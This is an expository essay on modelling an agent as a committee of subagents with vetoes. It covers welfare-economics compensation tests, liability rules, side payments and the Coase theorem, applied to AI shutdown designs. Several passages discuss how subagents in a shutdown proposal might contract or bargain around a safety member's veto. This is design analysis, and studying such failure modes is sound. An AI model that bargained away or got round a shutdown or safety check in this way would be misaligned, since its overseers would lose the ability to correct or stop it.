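# Compensation and bargaining as alternatives to unanimity among subagents

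## Committees of subagents and the unanimity rule

Decision theorists and AI researchers sometimes model a single agent as a group of subagents, parts that each have their own preferences. The agent might be a person torn between work and family, a company with several departments, or a computer program that has to be both quick and careful. A committee is a set of subagents whose joint decision determines what the whole agent does.

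Each member of a committee has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the member prefers. Since the members can disagree, the agent also needs a default action to take when the committee fails to agree. Common defaults are doing nothing and keeping whatever the agent already has.

Under the unanimity rule, the agent makes a change only if no member objects, so every member holds a veto. A member objects when the change would leave it with less utility than the default. Every change that passes therefore either makes no difference to any member or is a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one member better off and none worse off. The rule protects each member from loss, but it also blocks many actions that would greatly benefit some members and slightly harm others, including some sequences of actions that would leave every member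 better off. Scattered papers in economics and AI safety examine how far payments, contracts or bargaining can loosen the veto, and how much of the protection survives.

### From incomplete preferences to a committee

Textbook theories of rational choice assume that preferences are complete, meaning that given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't rank some pairs of options, and doesn't consider them equally good either. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the example of an agent choosing pizza toppings. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

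An indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free, and would make either swap if paid a penny. The agent in the example refuses to swap even when offered a small sweetener. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an essay on AI systems that people can switch off, describes this kind of gap as one where the agent "will not give up either to gain the other". No single utility function produces that behaviour. If pepperoni has the higher utility, the agent should swap mushroom for it; if the utilities are equal, any sweetener should be enough to make it swap.

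In a committee of two, suppose one member gets a utility of 1 from a pizza with pepperoni and 0 otherwise, and the other gets 1 from a pizza with mushroom and 0 otherwise. Plain cheese is then worth (0, 0) to the pair, pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). Adding a topping lowers neither member's utility, so the committee accepts it. Swapping one topping for the other, in either direction, lowers one member's utility by 1, and that member vetoes it.

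Wentworth's general claim is that any consistent preferences over finitely many options can be matched in this way. Preferences are consistent if they contain no cycles. (An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started.) For any pair of options the agent leaves unranked, Edward Szpilrajn's extension theorem guarantees that its preferences can be extended to a full ranking that puts the first option higher, and to another that puts the second higher. Each full ranking becomes one member's utility function, and the same is done for every unranked pair. The members then agree on everything the original agent preferred, and at least two of them disagree wherever it had no preference. The committee is finite because finitely many options have finitely many rankings.

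The smallest committee that can represent the preferences has as many members as their order dimension, which is two for the pizza. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, gives a case that needs three members, with three lower options and three upper ones. The agent prefers each upper option to two of the lower ones and cannot rank it against the third, its partner. Each move from a lower option to its upper partner needs a member who objects to it, and no member can object to two of these moves without ranking an option above itself. The same construction with n pairs needs n members, and Candeal shows that with infinitely many pairs no finite committee works.

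Much of this is older than the AI literature. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and replaces it with an "inertia assumption", under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. Wentworth's essay deals only with choices whose results are certain, and calls the extension to uncertainty a wide-open problem. Economists had already covered a neighbouring case. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) recounts how Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries (gambles with known probabilities). One option then ranks above another when every function in the family ranks it higher. Those results do not include Wentworth's other ingredient, an agent whose preferences depend on the path it has taken.

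Wentworth's main example of path dependence is a financial market. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, and that spread depends on past trades, so two markets facing the same prices can end up with different holdings. In general, no utility function over the market's total holdings captures this, but a committee of traders does, because each trader can refuse a trade that would leave them worse off.

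The unanimity rule only excludes options, so it can leave the agent with more than one. If the pizza agent has plain cheese and someone offers it a choice of pepperoni or mushroom, no subagent vetoes either trade, and the agent needs a further rule to choose between them.

### Describing an agent and building one

Wentworth's result shows that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if a committee ran it, but not that the agent contains anything like a committee. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that the family of utility functions may stand for several people who decide together, or for one person who is unsure about their own future tastes. Wentworth bets that a full account of the human brain would show several optimizers negotiating with one another, but offers this as a hypothesis to test.

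*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a neural network as a composition of subagents, each with its own beliefs and its own measure of welfare. The composition merges their beliefs by a weighted geometric average. The paper proves that, for any number of subagents from two upwards, there are beliefs, welfare measures and weights under which every subagent does strictly better in the composition than alone. The proof does not establish whether any trained network contains such a composition.

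A designer can build an AI as a committee of subagents. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* does this for an AI that its operators need to be able to turn off. The AI contains two subagents, one for its task and one for shutdown. Both must agree on the action at each step, so each has a veto by design. If they disagree, the AI takes a default action that the designer has chosen. The subagents might not keep to this rule, since they may gain by making contracts that fill in the committee's missing preferences.

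The unanimity rule appeals to designers because it prevents one member's concern from being sacrificed to another's. The usual alternative is to take the action with the highest weighted sum of the members' utilities. That requires an exchange rate between, say, finishing a job and staying within safety limits. If the rate is wrong, or the possible gains on one side are very large, the highest total will go to an action that gives up the other side entirely. A veto needs no exchange rate, because each member compares the proposed action with the default by its own standard, and a loss to any member blocks the action regardless of what the others would gain.

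But a veto only protects a member from ending up worse off than the default, which is little protection if the default is bad. A default can also be too good for one member. If it already gives that member the best outcome it can get, the member will veto any proposal that gives it anything less. The designers of the shutdown proposal acknowledge that if the default is to do nothing, which is the obvious choice, the shutdown subagent will veto everything unless it can somehow do better than that.

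### How much the vetoes block

Suppose each member objects to 5% of proposed actions, independently of the others. The probability that all n members accept an action is then 0.95^n. About 36% of actions pass with 20 members and about 0.6% with 100, even though each member would accept 95% of proposed actions.

A participant in the forum discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* turned this into an objection to using vetoes more widely. The participant granted that the two-member design plausibly solves the shutdown problem, but argued that controlling an AI's behaviour in detail would take exponentially many members with vetoes, so that even a small chance of each one objecting would make a veto certain. The number of members grows exponentially because requests combine. Ten yes-or-no features of a task allow 1,024 combinations. If each combination has its own member, and each member independently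 objects to one action in a thousand, only about 36% of actions would avoid a veto.

Another participant replied that the members need not be so different from one another. In the shutdown button example, the committee had one member for each moment at which someone might press the button. As the moments get closer together, the number of members grows, but neighbouring members become more alike and so object to the same things. The objector could accept this for the shutdown button, but pointed to unrelated requests such as building a fusion plant, baking a chocolate cake or starting a pottery company.

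One can calculate how much similarity helps. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, models a panel of language models whose mistakes are correlated because some questions are harder for all of them. The same formula works for objections. If every member still objects to 5% of actions, the share that gets through is as follows.

| Members | Independent objections | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
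| 5 | 77% | 81% | 89% |
| 20 | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 31% | 77% |

Even a weak correlation makes a significant difference for a large committee. So the reply weakens the objection only where members share most of their concerns.

In some settings, an extra veto blocks no additional changes. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) studies governments as sets of players who must all agree before a policy can change. Each player is a point in a space of policies and prefers whatever lies closer to that point. A new player whose point lies between those of the existing players is "absorbed" and blocks nothing new. If all the existing players favour a proposal, they are all on its side of the line (or, in more dimensions, the plane) halfway between it and the present policy, and so is anyone between them. The distance between players therefore matters, but their number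 matters only when newcomers bring a concern outside the range of the others. A designer who adds a safety member probably intends it to bring such a concern.

Similar members who object to the same things also miss the same things, so an action passes unopposed if none of them notices its harm. Liu measured something close to this in a panel of four language models from different developers. On competition mathematics (the AIME papers), the four never all gave the same wrong answer. They did so on 3.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions and on 14.3% of a broad multiple-choice test with ten options per question. These models were answering questions and had no utilities or vetoes, so the figures don't carry over directly. But they suggest that a designer who makes members alike to get more actions approved will lose some of the independent checking that vetoes are supposed to provide.

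How often a unanimity rule prevents action also depends on what the members have to agree about. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) analyses a close relative of the rule, an algorithm that combines several AI models and gives an answer only where enough of them overlap, abstaining otherwise. The overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability any of the models gives each answer. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9 to the power R, or about 12% after twenty. For long pieces of text, however, the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, and the algorithm may abstain nearly always, which the paper calls "safe but useless". Abstention is much less of a problem for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. A committee is therefore more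 likely to reach agreement when it votes on whether to take a given step than when it has to agree on every word of a long plan.

Tsebelis uses the European Union to show how unanimity can hold up change in human institutions. Its Council of Ministers worked by unanimity as a matter of custom until the member states signed the Single European Act, which brought in qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The voting rule was probably not the only cause, since governments willing to give up their vetoes may also have been unusually willing to legislate. Tsebelis doesn't treat this as an argument against vetoes in general, because whether one wants change to be easy depends on what one thinks of the status quo. Similarly, whether a designer wants it to be easy for subagents to depart from the default action depends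 on what the designer thinks of that action.

### Three members and three actions

The following example compares the ways of relaxing the veto in a committee with members A, B and C. They value actions in units of a budget they can transfer among themselves, such as hours of computing time. One unit is worth the same to each of them, an assumption economists call transferable utility. The default gives each member 0, and three actions are available.

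| Action | A | B | C | Total | Under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | passes |
| P | 6 | −2 | 1 | 5 | B vetoes |
| Q | −3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | A vetoes |

Only R passes. P would produce the largest total, but B would lose 2. If the agent took both P and Q, and the gains simply added up, the members would end with (3, 3, 2), which is better for all three than R. They never reach that outcome if they vote on one action at a time.

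There are several ways around the veto. P passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because A gains enough to cover B's loss and still come out ahead, whether or not A pays B anything. Set-price compensation lets P go ahead without B's consent, provided B receives a price fixed by a rule. With a side payment, A offers B a share of the gain in return for agreement, and B is free to refuse. The members could also make a binding contract in advance that commits B to let P through in exchange for A's vote on Q. Finally, they could bargain over a whole policy instead of voting on single actions. They would then agree on how the agent will act in every situation it may face, and if the talks failed, each member would receive its payoff from the default.

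## Compensation without consent: the Kaldor–Hicks test and payment at a set price

### The test and where it came from

By the 1930s, many economists had come to think that no scientific method could weigh one person's loss against another's gain. On that view, they could recommend only Pareto improvements, which benefit someone and harm no one. This left them in much the same position as a committee in which every member holds a veto, because almost every reform harms someone.

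Roy Harrod and Nicholas Kaldor argued over Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landlords and helped people who bought bread. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, Harrod wrote in 1938 that one could call the repeal a gain for the community only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense. Kaldor answered in 1939 that economists could do without that assumption. In a passage quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, he argues that it is enough to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who lost. He called it "a political question" whether the landlords should actually receive anything.

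Hicks took up the idea a few months later in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). He compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could replace them all with his own thermometer, which Hicks thought unscientific, or combine their readings, which requires weights that nobody can justify. Equal weights are only one possible choice. Hicks preferred Kaldor's solution and accepted any reform that would leave a net advantage after the losers were compensated. He didn't insist that the compensation be paid, but he regretted that past reforms had left behind "a roll of victims" and urged economists to consider each reform together with a way of compensating the losers.

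The test has two versions. Let x be the present state and y the proposed one. From each state, the members could reach other outcomes by redistributing what they have.

- y passes the Kaldor test against x if some redistribution of y is a Pareto improvement on x.
- y passes the Hicks test against x if no redistribution of x is a Pareto improvement on y.

A change passes the Kaldor test if the gainers could pay the losers to accept it, and the Hicks test if the losers could not pay the gainers to give it up. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) traces the Hicks test to an article that Hicks published in 1940. In 1939 he was still proposing the same test as Kaldor. Lozada (2021) proves that an outcome y passes the Hicks test against an outcome x exactly when x fails the Kaldor test against y.

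### What happens to the veto

In the committee of A, B and C, action P leads to payoffs of (6, −2, 1), against a default of (0, 0, 0). If A then gave 3 units to B, the payoffs would be (3, 1, 1), which is better than the default for every member, so P passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. Action Q leads to (−3, 5, 1) and also passes, because a transfer of 4 from B to A would make the payoffs (1, 1, 1). The test doesn't require either transfer to be made, and without them B ends up with −2 after P and A with −3 after Q.

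When utility is transferable, the test only requires comparing the totals of the members' payoffs, because transfers leave the total unchanged. If y has a higher total than x, the members could each take what they had in x and still have something left to share. If y's total is the same or lower, any redistribution that makes one member better off than in x must make another worse off. A change therefore passes the Kaldor test exactly when it raises the total, and passes the Hicks test exactly when it does not lower the total. Q and R both have a total of 3, so each passes the Hicks test against the other, but neither passes the Kaldor test.

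An agent that applies the test to all its options will choose the one with the highest total. It will choose P over R by 5 to 3, although every member would have accepted R and B is 3 units worse off under P. B's objection counts only as a −2 in the total. P would also pass if it gave A 1,000 units and left B 990 worse off.

Hicks rejected adding up satisfactions because doing so requires weights. A shared currency also applies weights, all of them equal, so the designer again needs the exchange rate that the veto made unnecessary. Suppose the designer's scale puts B's loss from P at 2 units, but a better scale would put it at 8. The true total is then −1, but the agent will still take P.

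Without transferable utility, a subagent can keep part of its veto. If B cares only about whether the agent stays within some safety limit, no amount of computing time makes up for a breach. A change that breaches the limit then fails the Kaldor test, because no redistribution can make it a Pareto improvement. B loses this protection once the designer sets an amount of computing time that counts as compensation for a breach.

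The test allows a gain that unanimity blocks. P and Q each pass on their own, so if both come up, the agent takes both and the members reach (3, 3, 2). But if Q never comes up, B is left with the loss from P.

Two other objections concern the hypothetical payment. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, note that arranging real compensation can cost so much that a good project becomes a bad one. If transfers within the committee used up 3 units, Q would have no surplus left. Lozada objects that the test favours the rich. A theft passes the test whenever the thief could and would have paid what the victim would accept, but the same theft by someone too poor to pay fails. In a committee, members with large budgets could have the same advantage, unless a unit is worth the same to everyone.

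### Reversals and cycles

The test has a different problem when the members have no shared currency. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it can approve a change and then approve undoing it. Suppose a committee of two is in state 1, where its members get (5, 5) and could redistribute their resources to get (3, 9). A proposed change leads to state 2, where they get (2, 8) and could redistribute to get (6, 6).

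The change passes the Kaldor test because (6, 6) is better for both members than (5, 5). Once the agent has made the change, going back also passes, because (3, 9) is better for both than (2, 8). Since the agent never carries out either redistribution, it can go back and forth between (5, 5) and (2, 8) forever. The Hicks test would block both moves, the first because of (3, 9) and the second because of (6, 6). In both states, redistribution would raise the total from 10 to 12, which could not happen if a transferred unit were worth the same to both members.

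Just and colleagues discuss an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. A man has two units of wheat, and a woman has one unit of cotton. A project would leave him with one unit of wheat and her with two of cotton. Both would rather have one unit of each good than two units of either. After the project, she could give him a unit of cotton, which would leave him better off than at the start and her no worse off. Before the project, he could give her a unit of wheat, which would leave her better off than the project would and him no worse off. So both carrying out the project and cancelling it pass the test.

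The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law traces Scitovsky's result to changes that increase the supply of one good and reduce the supply of another. If there is only one good, or if relative prices stay fixed, adding up gains and losses causes no contradiction. An AI agent whose members share a single budget of computing time is therefore safe from reversals, but an agent that trades processing time for memory may not be.

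Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the Kaldor test and the change back fails it. This prevents the agent from switching back and forth between two states. It also blocks changes that pass the Kaldor test but leave everyone worse off, a problem Lozada describes. Suppose a change lowers the utilities of a committee's two members from (5, 5) to (4, 4). The new state has more of every resource, but each member holds what the other needs. If redistributing the resources would give (6, 6), the change passes the Kaldor test. It fails Scitovsky's test because going back to (5, 5) would make both members better off, so the change back passes the Kaldor test too.

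Even the two-way test can produce a cycle when there are more than two states. In the following example, each state allows just one redistribution.

| State | Members' payoffs | After redistribution | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 8) | (9, 3) | Z |
| Y | (5, 5) | (3, 9) | X |
| Z | (8, 2) | (6, 6) | Y |

Y beats X because (3, 9) is better for both members than (2, 8), while neither outcome available from X is better for both than (5, 5). The other two comparisons work the same way. *Why the Kaldor-Hicks criterion can be non-transitive* uses a diagram to show a related case of four states where each state beats the one before it but the last doesn't beat the first. Economists call both failures intransitivity.

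A chain of Pareto improvements can never lead back to its starting point, because at least one member would have to prefer the starting point to itself. The unanimity rule therefore prevents cycles. Under the compensation test, the committee can cycle even when every member's preferences are consistent, and if each move uses up a little of the budget, it returns to where it began with less of its budget left.

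W. M. Gorman found the condition that prevents this, which is that the states' utility frontiers must not cross. A state's utility frontier is the curve of all the outcomes it makes available through redistribution. If the frontiers of states 1 and 2 are straight lines through the points given above, they cross at (4, 7). State 1 offers the better outcomes on one side of the crossing, and state 2 offers them on the other. Gravel (2001), in *On the difficulty of combining actual and potential criteria*, proves that, in a standard economic setting, Gorman's condition is necessary and sufficient for avoiding intransitivity.

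Paul Samuelson proposed in 1950 that economists call one state better than another only if its whole frontier lies outside the other's. If the frontiers cross, his rule doesn't rank the two states, so a committee that adopted it would have incomplete preferences again. With transferable utility, each frontier consists of all the payoffs that add up to a given total, and frontiers with different totals are parallel, so they never cross. Transferable utility therefore makes the Kaldor–Hicks test consistent and also reduces it to comparing total payoffs.

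### How rare reversals are

Several economists think that reversals hardly matter in practice. Schmitz and Zerbe conclude that the circumstances in which they occur are "severely limited". According to Just and colleagues, a reversal under fixed technology requires an inferior good, meaning one that people want less of as they get richer. With changing technology, it requires that the new methods allow more of some combinations of goods and less of others. A reversal can't happen if the gainers actually pay, or if the available resources are already put to their best use in one of the two states.

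The argument about inferior goods compares two prices for the same change: the most a person would pay to get it (the buying price) and the least that person would accept to forgo it (the selling price). For ordinary goods, the selling price is at least as high as the buying price. A change passes the test if the buying prices add up to more than zero, and a reversal would require the selling prices to add up to less than zero. Both can be true only if someone's selling price is lower than their buying price.

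These conditions for a reversal don't show how often reversals occur among actual decisions, and the judgement that the conditions seldom hold is open to dispute. *Welfare economics*, a post on the blog Interfluidity, argues that reversals and cycles become more likely as the number of people and goods grows. Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, point out that changes in the law can easily raise an economy's capacity to produce one good and lower its capacity to produce another. Richard Zerbe is also an author of the two papers that play reversals down.

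The way economists measure gains and losses creates a further difficulty. They commonly add up money values, such as the most each gainer could give up after the change without being worse off than before. The New Palgrave reports that when society moves from one efficient state to another and relative prices change, this total is generally positive for both the move and its reverse. Such contradictions are then "the rule, not the exception", even where the original test would approve neither move.

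For a committee of subagents, the risk of reversals depends more on the choice of currency than on how often they have occurred in public policy. A single budget with a fixed value rules them out. If the members bid against each other for several scarce resources, relative prices may change with every decision, so the designer can't assume that reversals are rare.

### Whether losses even out

Another defence of the test admits that some people lose from each decision, but relies on the combined effect of many decisions. Zerbe and Scott would drop hypothetical compensation and adopt every project whose benefits exceed its costs, arguing that someone who loses from one project will gain from others. As the number of projects grows, each person's average result should approach the average for the population, which is positive.

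The argument requires that gains and losses fall on people at random, and that winning or losing once doesn't affect anyone's chances the next time. Zerbe and Scott tested it with simulations of up to 100 projects, in which a random group of people shared the benefits of each project and everyone paid for it through taxes. When they divided the costs as the US income tax does, about 90% of people came out ahead, a level reached after only about 20 projects. The top 10% of earners paid about 70% of the costs, which explains most of the remaining 10%. When everyone paid the same, nobody ended up worse off in most simulations.

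The result also held when forecasts were poor. Even if 40% of the approved projects cost more than they were worth, 78% of people came out ahead on average. It depended more on whether earlier winners were likelier to win again. In another set of simulations, each win raised a person's chance of benefiting from the next project, and each loss lowered it. When this effect was below 10% per project, 91% of simulations left at least nine people in ten better off. For effects of up to 30%, 60% did. Beyond that, the results varied so much that Zerbe and Scott no longer expected nearly everyone to gain.

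These simulations describe taxpayers, but we can do the same calculation for A, B and C. Suppose the agent faces a long series of decisions, each either another P or another Q, and approves them all. The average payoffs per decision depend on how often Q comes up.

| Share of decisions that are Q | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| 20% | 4.2 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 80% | −1.2 | 3.6 | 1 |

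If P and Q are equally likely, the defence works well. After 20 decisions, A has about a 6% chance of being behind and B has about a 2% chance, and both chances shrink with further decisions. A and B both gain on average as long as Q makes up between two sevenths and two thirds of the decisions.

Outside that range, the same mathematics makes one of them more likely to lose overall as the series gets longer. If only one decision in five is a Q, the chance that B is ahead falls from 32% after ten decisions to 2% after a hundred. If Q never comes up, B loses 200 units over a hundred decisions.

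If a committee includes a safety member, that member is likely to lose repeatedly, because much of what the agent does for its task will reduce safety. Shortcuts that save time, for example, tend to add risk. Few decisions will make up for these losses, so the defence is weakest for the member whose veto the designer most wanted.

It also matters who proposes the actions. Zerbe and Scott consider the possibility that rich people influence which projects come up for approval, which would leave a "stacked deck" even if the government then applied the test fairly. Similarly, if an agent's task subagent generates most of the proposals, most of them will probably suit that subagent. Zerbe and Scott also warn of a downward spiral, in which people who have already lost a lot can afford to pay less to avoid later losses, so their losses count for less and less. This could happen to a subagent if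 the agent measured that subagent's losses by what it could bid from a shrinking budget.

Zerbe and Scott suggest looking back at who has lost and giving those people more favourable projects later. An agent could do the same by keeping a running account of each member's gains and losses. But it would need to have actions available that benefit the members who are behind, and it can't undo a permanent loss.

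### Forced sale at a set price

If the agent can't rely on later decisions to make up for a loss, it can require the subagent that gains to pay the one that loses at once. It then has to decide who sets the price. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) set out the main alternatives for the law. They start from entitlements, which settle who prevails when interests conflict, such as whether one neighbour may make noise or the other may have silence.

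Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must offer a price that its holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's permission by paying a price that a court or another public body sets, even if the holder thinks it is worth more. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the unanimity rule protects every subagent's default payoff with a property rule, and set-price compensation replaces that with a liability rule.

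Calabresi and Melamed explain why a society might want forced sales with the example of Guidacres, a tract of land divided among 1,000 owners. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, which makes $8 million for the whole tract. The 100,000 citizens of a neighbouring town would pay an average of $100 each to have a park there, or $10 million in total. The sale would benefit everyone, but each owner has a reason to hold out for a larger part of the $2 million surplus. If enough of them do, their combined price will exceed $10 million and the town will get no park. Citizens can also pretend not to care about the park and hope that others will pay for it.

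A public valuation with compulsory payment and a compulsory tax avoids both problems. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) describes the result as a copy of what the market would have done, because the entitlement goes, without negotiation, to whoever values it most. A large committee in which every member can veto an action has the same problem as Guidacres, because even members that would lose very little could hold up the action to get a bigger payment.

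But nobody knows what the land is worth to each owner. One of them, whom Calabresi and Melamed call Taney, says he wouldn't sell for less than $12,000, although neighbours have sold identical parcels for $10,000. He may be bluffing or attached to the place. The state usually pays the "objective" value and accepts that it will sometimes pay too much or too little.

This is why Calabresi and Melamed don't want to turn every property rule into a liability rule. If a thief only had to pay the official value of what he took, his willingness to pay would show that it was worth at least that much to him, but not that he valued it more than its owner did. They favour a liability rule where bargaining in advance is impractical, as it is between drivers and the people they might injure. Where the parties can bargain easily, they see no efficiency reason to let anyone deliberately take things without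 consent.

Later writers have disputed that last point. *Optional Law in Property* describes a literature in which various forms of liability rule perform better even when bargaining is easy, and a reply from property scholars that the literature's examples don't really concern property. Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning favours keeping the veto and letting members bargain when an agent has only a few members and they can exchange offers quickly. But fast communication doesn't remove the incentive to hold out, so the case for forced sales gets stronger as the number of members who must consent grows.

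### Nozick's objections

Calabresi and Melamed mostly discuss which rule is more efficient. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks whether people may violate one another's rights if they compensate the victims. He defines full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the act hadn't happened. He gives several reasons for not allowing every harm that is fully compensated.

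One objection is that full compensation gives the whole benefit of the exchange to the person who does the harm. If A pays B exactly 2 for the loss from P, A keeps 4 and B ends up where it started. If A had needed B's consent, B could have asked for any price up to 6. A rule of full compensation therefore imposes the bargain that is best for A, and Nozick finds no reason why all exchanges should take place on those terms. A rule could instead require the price that the two would have agreed on, but he argues that the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

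Another of Nozick's reasons for prohibiting such acts, even when victims are compensated, is the fear they cause. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and received $2,000 in damages might think the neighbour lucky. The same person would be frightened to learn that a stranger may break their arm next month and will pay them $2,000 if he does. A system that allowed compensated assaults would frighten everyone, including people who were never attacked, and nobody would compensate those people for their fear. Nozick concludes that society has a legitimate interest in prohibiting acts of this kind.

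He also points out that if offenders pay only when caught, their expected payment is less than the harm they cause, so compensation alone may not deter them. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and some people may cause more damage than they can pay for. He also objects that a system that lets others override a person's plans for a fee treats that person as a means to other people's ends.

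Nozick doesn't want to prohibit every act that lacks prior consent, since this would put people at risk of punishment for accidents. He is willing to consider allowing an act with compensation if people don't dread it and if finding the victim or reaching an agreement would be impossible or very costly. He admits that he has no precise principle for drawing the line.

Only some of these arguments apply to subagents. A subagent whose utility depends only on final outcomes doesn't fear a fully compensated loss, and it isn't obvious that using a subagent as a means wrongs it. The arguments about dividing the gains and undetected harm don't depend on feelings or rights, so they apply to subagents as much as to people. If the agent notices only half of the losses that A causes B, a price of 2 amounts to an average price of 1.

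### When the price is wrong

Suppose the rule lets A impose P on B at a fixed price, and A goes ahead whenever its gain exceeds the price.

| Price A must pay B | A | B | C | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 | P goes ahead |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | P goes ahead |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | P goes ahead |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A prefers the default |

B's true loss is 2. At a price of 1, B is still worse off than under the default and cannot refuse. B is paid each time the agent takes P but still loses 1 unit each time, so after 20 such decisions it has lost 20 units. At a price of 7, A would have to pay more than P is worth to it, so the agent doesn't take P, which would have raised the total by 5.

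A low price can also allow actions that the Kaldor–Hicks test would reject. Suppose an action gives A 1.5, takes 2 from B and doesn't affect C. It lowers the total by 0.5, so it fails the test. At a price of 1, A still gains 0.5 by taking it, and B loses 1 after being paid. More generally, when the price is below B's loss, A will take any action that gives it an amount between the two, even though the action lowers the total.

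A committee that compensates at a set price therefore needs an accurate measure of each member's loss. The Kaldor–Hicks test needs one too, but it at least compares the estimated loss with the gain. Under a set price, the gainer compares its own gain only with what it has to pay.

The designer could ask B how much it would lose, but B has a reason to exaggerate, because a higher price means a larger payment as long as A still goes ahead. If the rule accepted any figure B gave, B could again veto P by naming a price above 6.

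## Side payments that an objecting member accepts

If B may name its own price for P, it regains its veto and can also sell its agreement. A can offer a side payment, and B can accept, refuse or ask for more. When A pays B an amount t, P leaves the three members with (6 − t, t − 2, 1). B does at least as well as under the default if t is 2 or more, and so does A if t is 6 or less. Any payment in that range makes P, which B would otherwise block, a Pareto improvement. For example, a payment of 4 gives (2, 2, 1).

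The range narrows if the agent can take only one of P and R. R would give 1 each to A and B without any payment, so B will want at least 3 to agree to P, and A will pay at most 5.

With transferable utility, a side payment can make an action acceptable to everyone and better for someone exactly when the action passes the Kaldor test against the default. But with side payments, B actually receives the compensation and decides whether it is enough, so the designer doesn't have to estimate B's loss. The action that raises A's utility by 1.5 and lowers B's by 2 was allowed under a fixed price of 1, but it stays blocked here because B needs at least 2 and A will pay at most 1.5.

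### From Wicksell to the Coase theorem

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell applied this reasoning to taxes in an 1896 essay. If a public project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way of sharing the cost that leaves every taxpayer better off, so if nobody can find one that all will accept, the project probably isn't worth having. According to the online economics library Econlib, Wicksell argued that a unanimity requirement would make the people who benefit from a programme pay for it. James Buchanan found this persuasive, translated the essay into English and later developed the idea with Gordon Tullock.

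In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock assess voting rules by the harm that other people's decisions may do to someone and the time and effort of reaching agreement. As a rule requires more people to agree, the harm falls and the time and effort rise. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* leaves out the time and effort to examine what is special about unanimity when people can compensate one another. When they include them again, they find full unanimity unworkable in practice and consider modified versions that Econlib calls "workable unanimity".

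Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that no procedure can free everyone from the authority of others, which is a political objection to the whole tradition. For example, a member who vetoes a change makes the others live with the default. Side payments soften this, because the others can at least try to buy the change.

Unanimity may also improve the proposals. In *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, Bond and Eraslan (2007) show that when the proposer chooses a proposal with the voting rule in mind, unanimity leaves voters better off in many circumstances and sometimes benefits the proposer too. Earlier research had found that unanimity makes voters worse off by destroying information, but it assumed that the same proposal would come up under every voting rule. In a committee where the task subagent makes most of the proposals, a veto forces it to offer something that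 even the hardest member to please will accept.

Economists derive the Coase theorem from a 1960 article by Ronald Coase. As Jackson and Wilkie (2002) summarize it in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, rational parties will agree on an efficient outcome if they have well-defined rights, share the same information, and can bargain and make binding contracts at no cost. In one of the paper's examples, a steel mill harms a laundry. If the harm exceeds what the mill gains by causing it, the laundry can pay the mill to cut back.

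In a committee, the veto gives B a well-defined right to its default payoff. If B lost that right and A could take P without asking, B would pay up to 2 to prevent P, but A would want at least 6 to give it up, so the agent would still take P. B ends up with between 0 and 4 with the veto, and −2 without it. The action worth 1.5 to A and −2 to B doesn't happen in either case, because B would veto it if it could and otherwise pay A between 1.5 and 2 not to take it. So where Coase's conditions hold and utility is transferable, the veto affects how much each member gets but not what the agent does.

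### What subagents could pay with

A subagent needs to compensate other subagents with something they want. The obvious candidates are shares of a resource budget, computing time, and influence over later decisions.

Wentworth's market of traders already has a currency of this kind. In *Why Subagents?*, the traders can respond to an outside offer by trading among themselves until the offer suits everyone. A committee with an internal currency therefore accepts more offers than one without. But the committee's later choices will depend on past payments, just as the market's choices depend on past trades.

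Computing time can compensate a member only if it can use the time, for example to search for better plans or check for dangers. A budget of money or energy has wider uses, but it too will win agreement only from members that need those resources to pursue their goals.

A could compensate B with influence over a later decision. Unanimity often leaves several acceptable actions, as when the pizza agent has plain cheese and someone offers it pepperoni or mushroom, and A could let B choose the next time this happens. Since all members would keep their vetoes, nobody could use such a choice to push another member below the default.

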